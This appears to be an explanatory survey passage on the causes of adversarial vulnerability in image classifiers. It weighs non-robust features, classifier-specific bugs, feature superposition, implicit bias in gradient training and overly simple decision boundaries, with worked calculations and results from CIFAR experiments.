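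"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reaches a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, since it says that other causes may exist alongside non-robust features. It also says its theory fits the finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more data. If robust training makes a network discard fragile features, the network has less usable information in each image and so needs more images.

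### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replies that some adversarial examples are aberrations of the classifier and don't reflect any property of the data distribution. As Ilyas and colleagues describe his experiment, he constructed perturbations that fooled one network but were designed not to transfer to others. A new network trained on these perturbations didn't learn to classify ordinary images well.

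A single network can therefore have two kinds of adversarial example. In one kind, the perturbations contain patterns that help to classify new images, while in the other they exploit peculiarities of that network. Overfitting could cause some of the second kind, but so could random initial weights and other details of training. Ilyas and colleagues accept that Nakkiran's examples don't use non-robust features, but reply that such features are enough to keep a network vulnerable even without any other cause.

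*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) raises a different objection. An attack that pushes an image towards the class "deer" may also add faint traces of features that people would recognise in a deer, and the new network could learn from those. Goh estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random target classes. That leaves most of the accuracy to non-robust features, although the traces may contribute more than he estimated. In the version that always used the next class, any such traces had to compete with the clearly visible features of the original image, which pointed to the wrong answer.

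If adversarial examples come from non-robust features, they should transfer best between networks that learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50, then measured their accuracy on ordinary test images. After standard training instead, the architectures that had scored highest were also the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Overfitting to accidents in the training data doesn't predict this relationship.

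"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also describes an attempt to remove non-robust features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 training image, the researchers picked another at random and altered it until an adversarially trained network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the first. They gave the altered image the first image's label, then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way.

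| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ℓ2 budget 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary training on images built with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary training on images built with an adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial training on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |

Changing the training images made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, so how fragile such networks are depends on their training data. But this experiment doesn't show whether the fragility came from non-robust features or from accidents of the sample, because the adversarially trained network may have filtered out both. The experiment with perturbed, relabelled images is better evidence on that question.

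### Interference between stored features

Some researchers suspect that the way a network stores features also makes it vulnerable to adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. When the network reads one feature, it also picks up a little of the others.

Suppose a layer stores 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, each as a random direction of length 1. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.08. If an attacker targets one feature by changing each of the other 999 by 0.02, always with the sign that does the most damage, the reading of the target feature shifts by about 999 × 0.08 × 0.02 ≈ 1.6, which is enough to hide a feature with a strength of 1. The small changes add up as in the linear explanation, but across features instead of pixels.

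This mechanism doesn't require noisy labels or a small training set, since every stored feature could be a real pattern. If it is correct, networks should become more vulnerable as they store more features in the same number of dimensions. It is compatible with overfitting, because an accidental pattern that the network memorised would take up storage space like any other feature and could add to the interference.

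### Training that selects fragile networks

Gradient training favours some ways of fitting the data over others, even without an explicit penalty. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. It could produce a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the data equally well.

Melamed and colleagues describe a theorem that Vardi and colleagues proved in 2022 about two-layer networks whose training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. If training continues indefinitely, it can only converge to networks that misclassify some slightly altered version of each training input. The theorem applies only when the number of training examples is strictly limited, and it covers only attacks on those examples, so it doesn't establish whether the network classifies new inputs well.

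Frei and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that, under certain conditions, gradient training finds networks that classify new inputs accurately but are fragile, even though robust networks exist for the same data. In their proof, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs, and the network gives every example that contributes to the sum a score of exactly 1 in favour of its own class.

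A simplified calculation shows why such a network is fragile. It uses 100 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, 50 from each class. Each input has a length of 100, and all are at right angles to one another. The score for a new input is its dot product with the sum of the positive-class inputs minus the sum of the negative-class inputs, divided by 10,000.

1. Each training input gets a score of 1 or −1, so the classifier fits the data perfectly.
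2. The score's gradient has a length of 0.1, so the boundary is 10 units from every training input.
3. The nearest training input of the other class is about 141 units away.

To reach the boundary, the attacker moves the input slightly away from all 50 examples of its own class and slightly towards all 50 examples of the other class. Each movement is only 1 unit long, but the effects on the score add up. With 400 training inputs instead of 100, the boundary would be 5 units away.

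A network with 100 neurons could avoid this if each neuron responded only when an input was more than halfway towards matching one training example. Small movements towards many other examples would then have no effect, because none of them would reach the threshold. The margin at every training input would be 50 units, five times as large as before. Both classifiers fit the same correctly labelled data, so the difference in their margins doesn't come from one fitting more noise than the other.

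Theorems on implicit bias predict that a network can be fragile even when it doesn't overfit and could have represented a robust solution. Mickisch and colleagues' finding that adversarial training gave the same architectures larger margins is consistent with this. The theorems cover simple networks and special data, so they don't show how much of an image network's vulnerability comes from implicit bias. Implicit bias can also make overfitting more harmful because it affects how a network fits noise, as in Paleka and Sanyal's comparison of two learners that fitted the same wrong labels.

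### Boundaries that are too simple

Sanyal and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces boundaries that are too simple, as well as the overly complicated ones usually blamed in the overfitting account. In their two-dimensional example, the data form small clusters around points with whole-number coordinates. The class of each cluster depends on whether the coordinates of its point add up to an even or odd number.

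Suppose the only clusters are at points such as (3, 3) and (3, 4), where the second coordinate equals the first or exceeds it by 1. A diagonal line can separate the two classes, with an ℓ∞ margin of 0.25 at the centre of each cluster. A classifier that rounds both coordinates to the nearest whole number and checks whether their sum is even has a margin of 0.5 at the same points, the largest possible. Its boundary looks like a chessboard, which seems much more complicated than a line.

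The chessboard is no harder to learn in the statistical sense, however. One standard measure of a set of classifiers is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of the parity classifiers in this example is slightly lower than that of straight lines. A boundary can therefore look complicated without making overfitting more likely.

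The theorem based on this example shows that the problem can arise without label noise. As the sample grows, the straight boundary's error on unattacked inputs tends to zero, but some inputs remain vulnerable. The theorem guarantees an adversarial error of only 0.05%, so it shows that simple boundaries can cause vulnerability but doesn't show that they cause much of it.

Sanyal and colleagues also tested whether more detailed labels lead to more robust boundaries. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrow classes grouped into 20 broad ones. They trained one ResNet-50 directly on the broad classes and another on the narrow classes, then added up the second network's scores within each group to predict the broad class. The second network had lower adversarial error at every perturbation budget they tried.

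This is hard to explain if vulnerability comes only from overly complicated boundaries, because separating 100 classes calls for a more detailed boundary than separating 20. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that narrow labels lead the network to learn more meaningful features. But they used only PGD attacks, and adding up scores could change how well PGD's gradients work. A stronger set of attacks would make the evidence more convincing.

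Overfitting and a poor choice of boundary can also work together. In another theorem, Sanyal and colleagues place inputs in short intervals around whole numbers. The true class depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number, but some training labels are wrong. If the relevant digits are the first and third from the right, for example, 4 (100 in binary) has one 1 among them and belongs to one class, while 5 (101) has two and belongs to the other.

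A learner that looks for a rule of this kind can't fit the wrong labels, because such a rule makes the same prediction for every number in an interval. With enough data, the learner makes some training errors but has no test error and no adversarial error for budgets below ¼. Another learner can choose intervals of any length and assign each to a class. It can fit every wrong label by putting a tiny interval around each mislabeled number. It still has no test error, but its adversarial error is then at least 10%.
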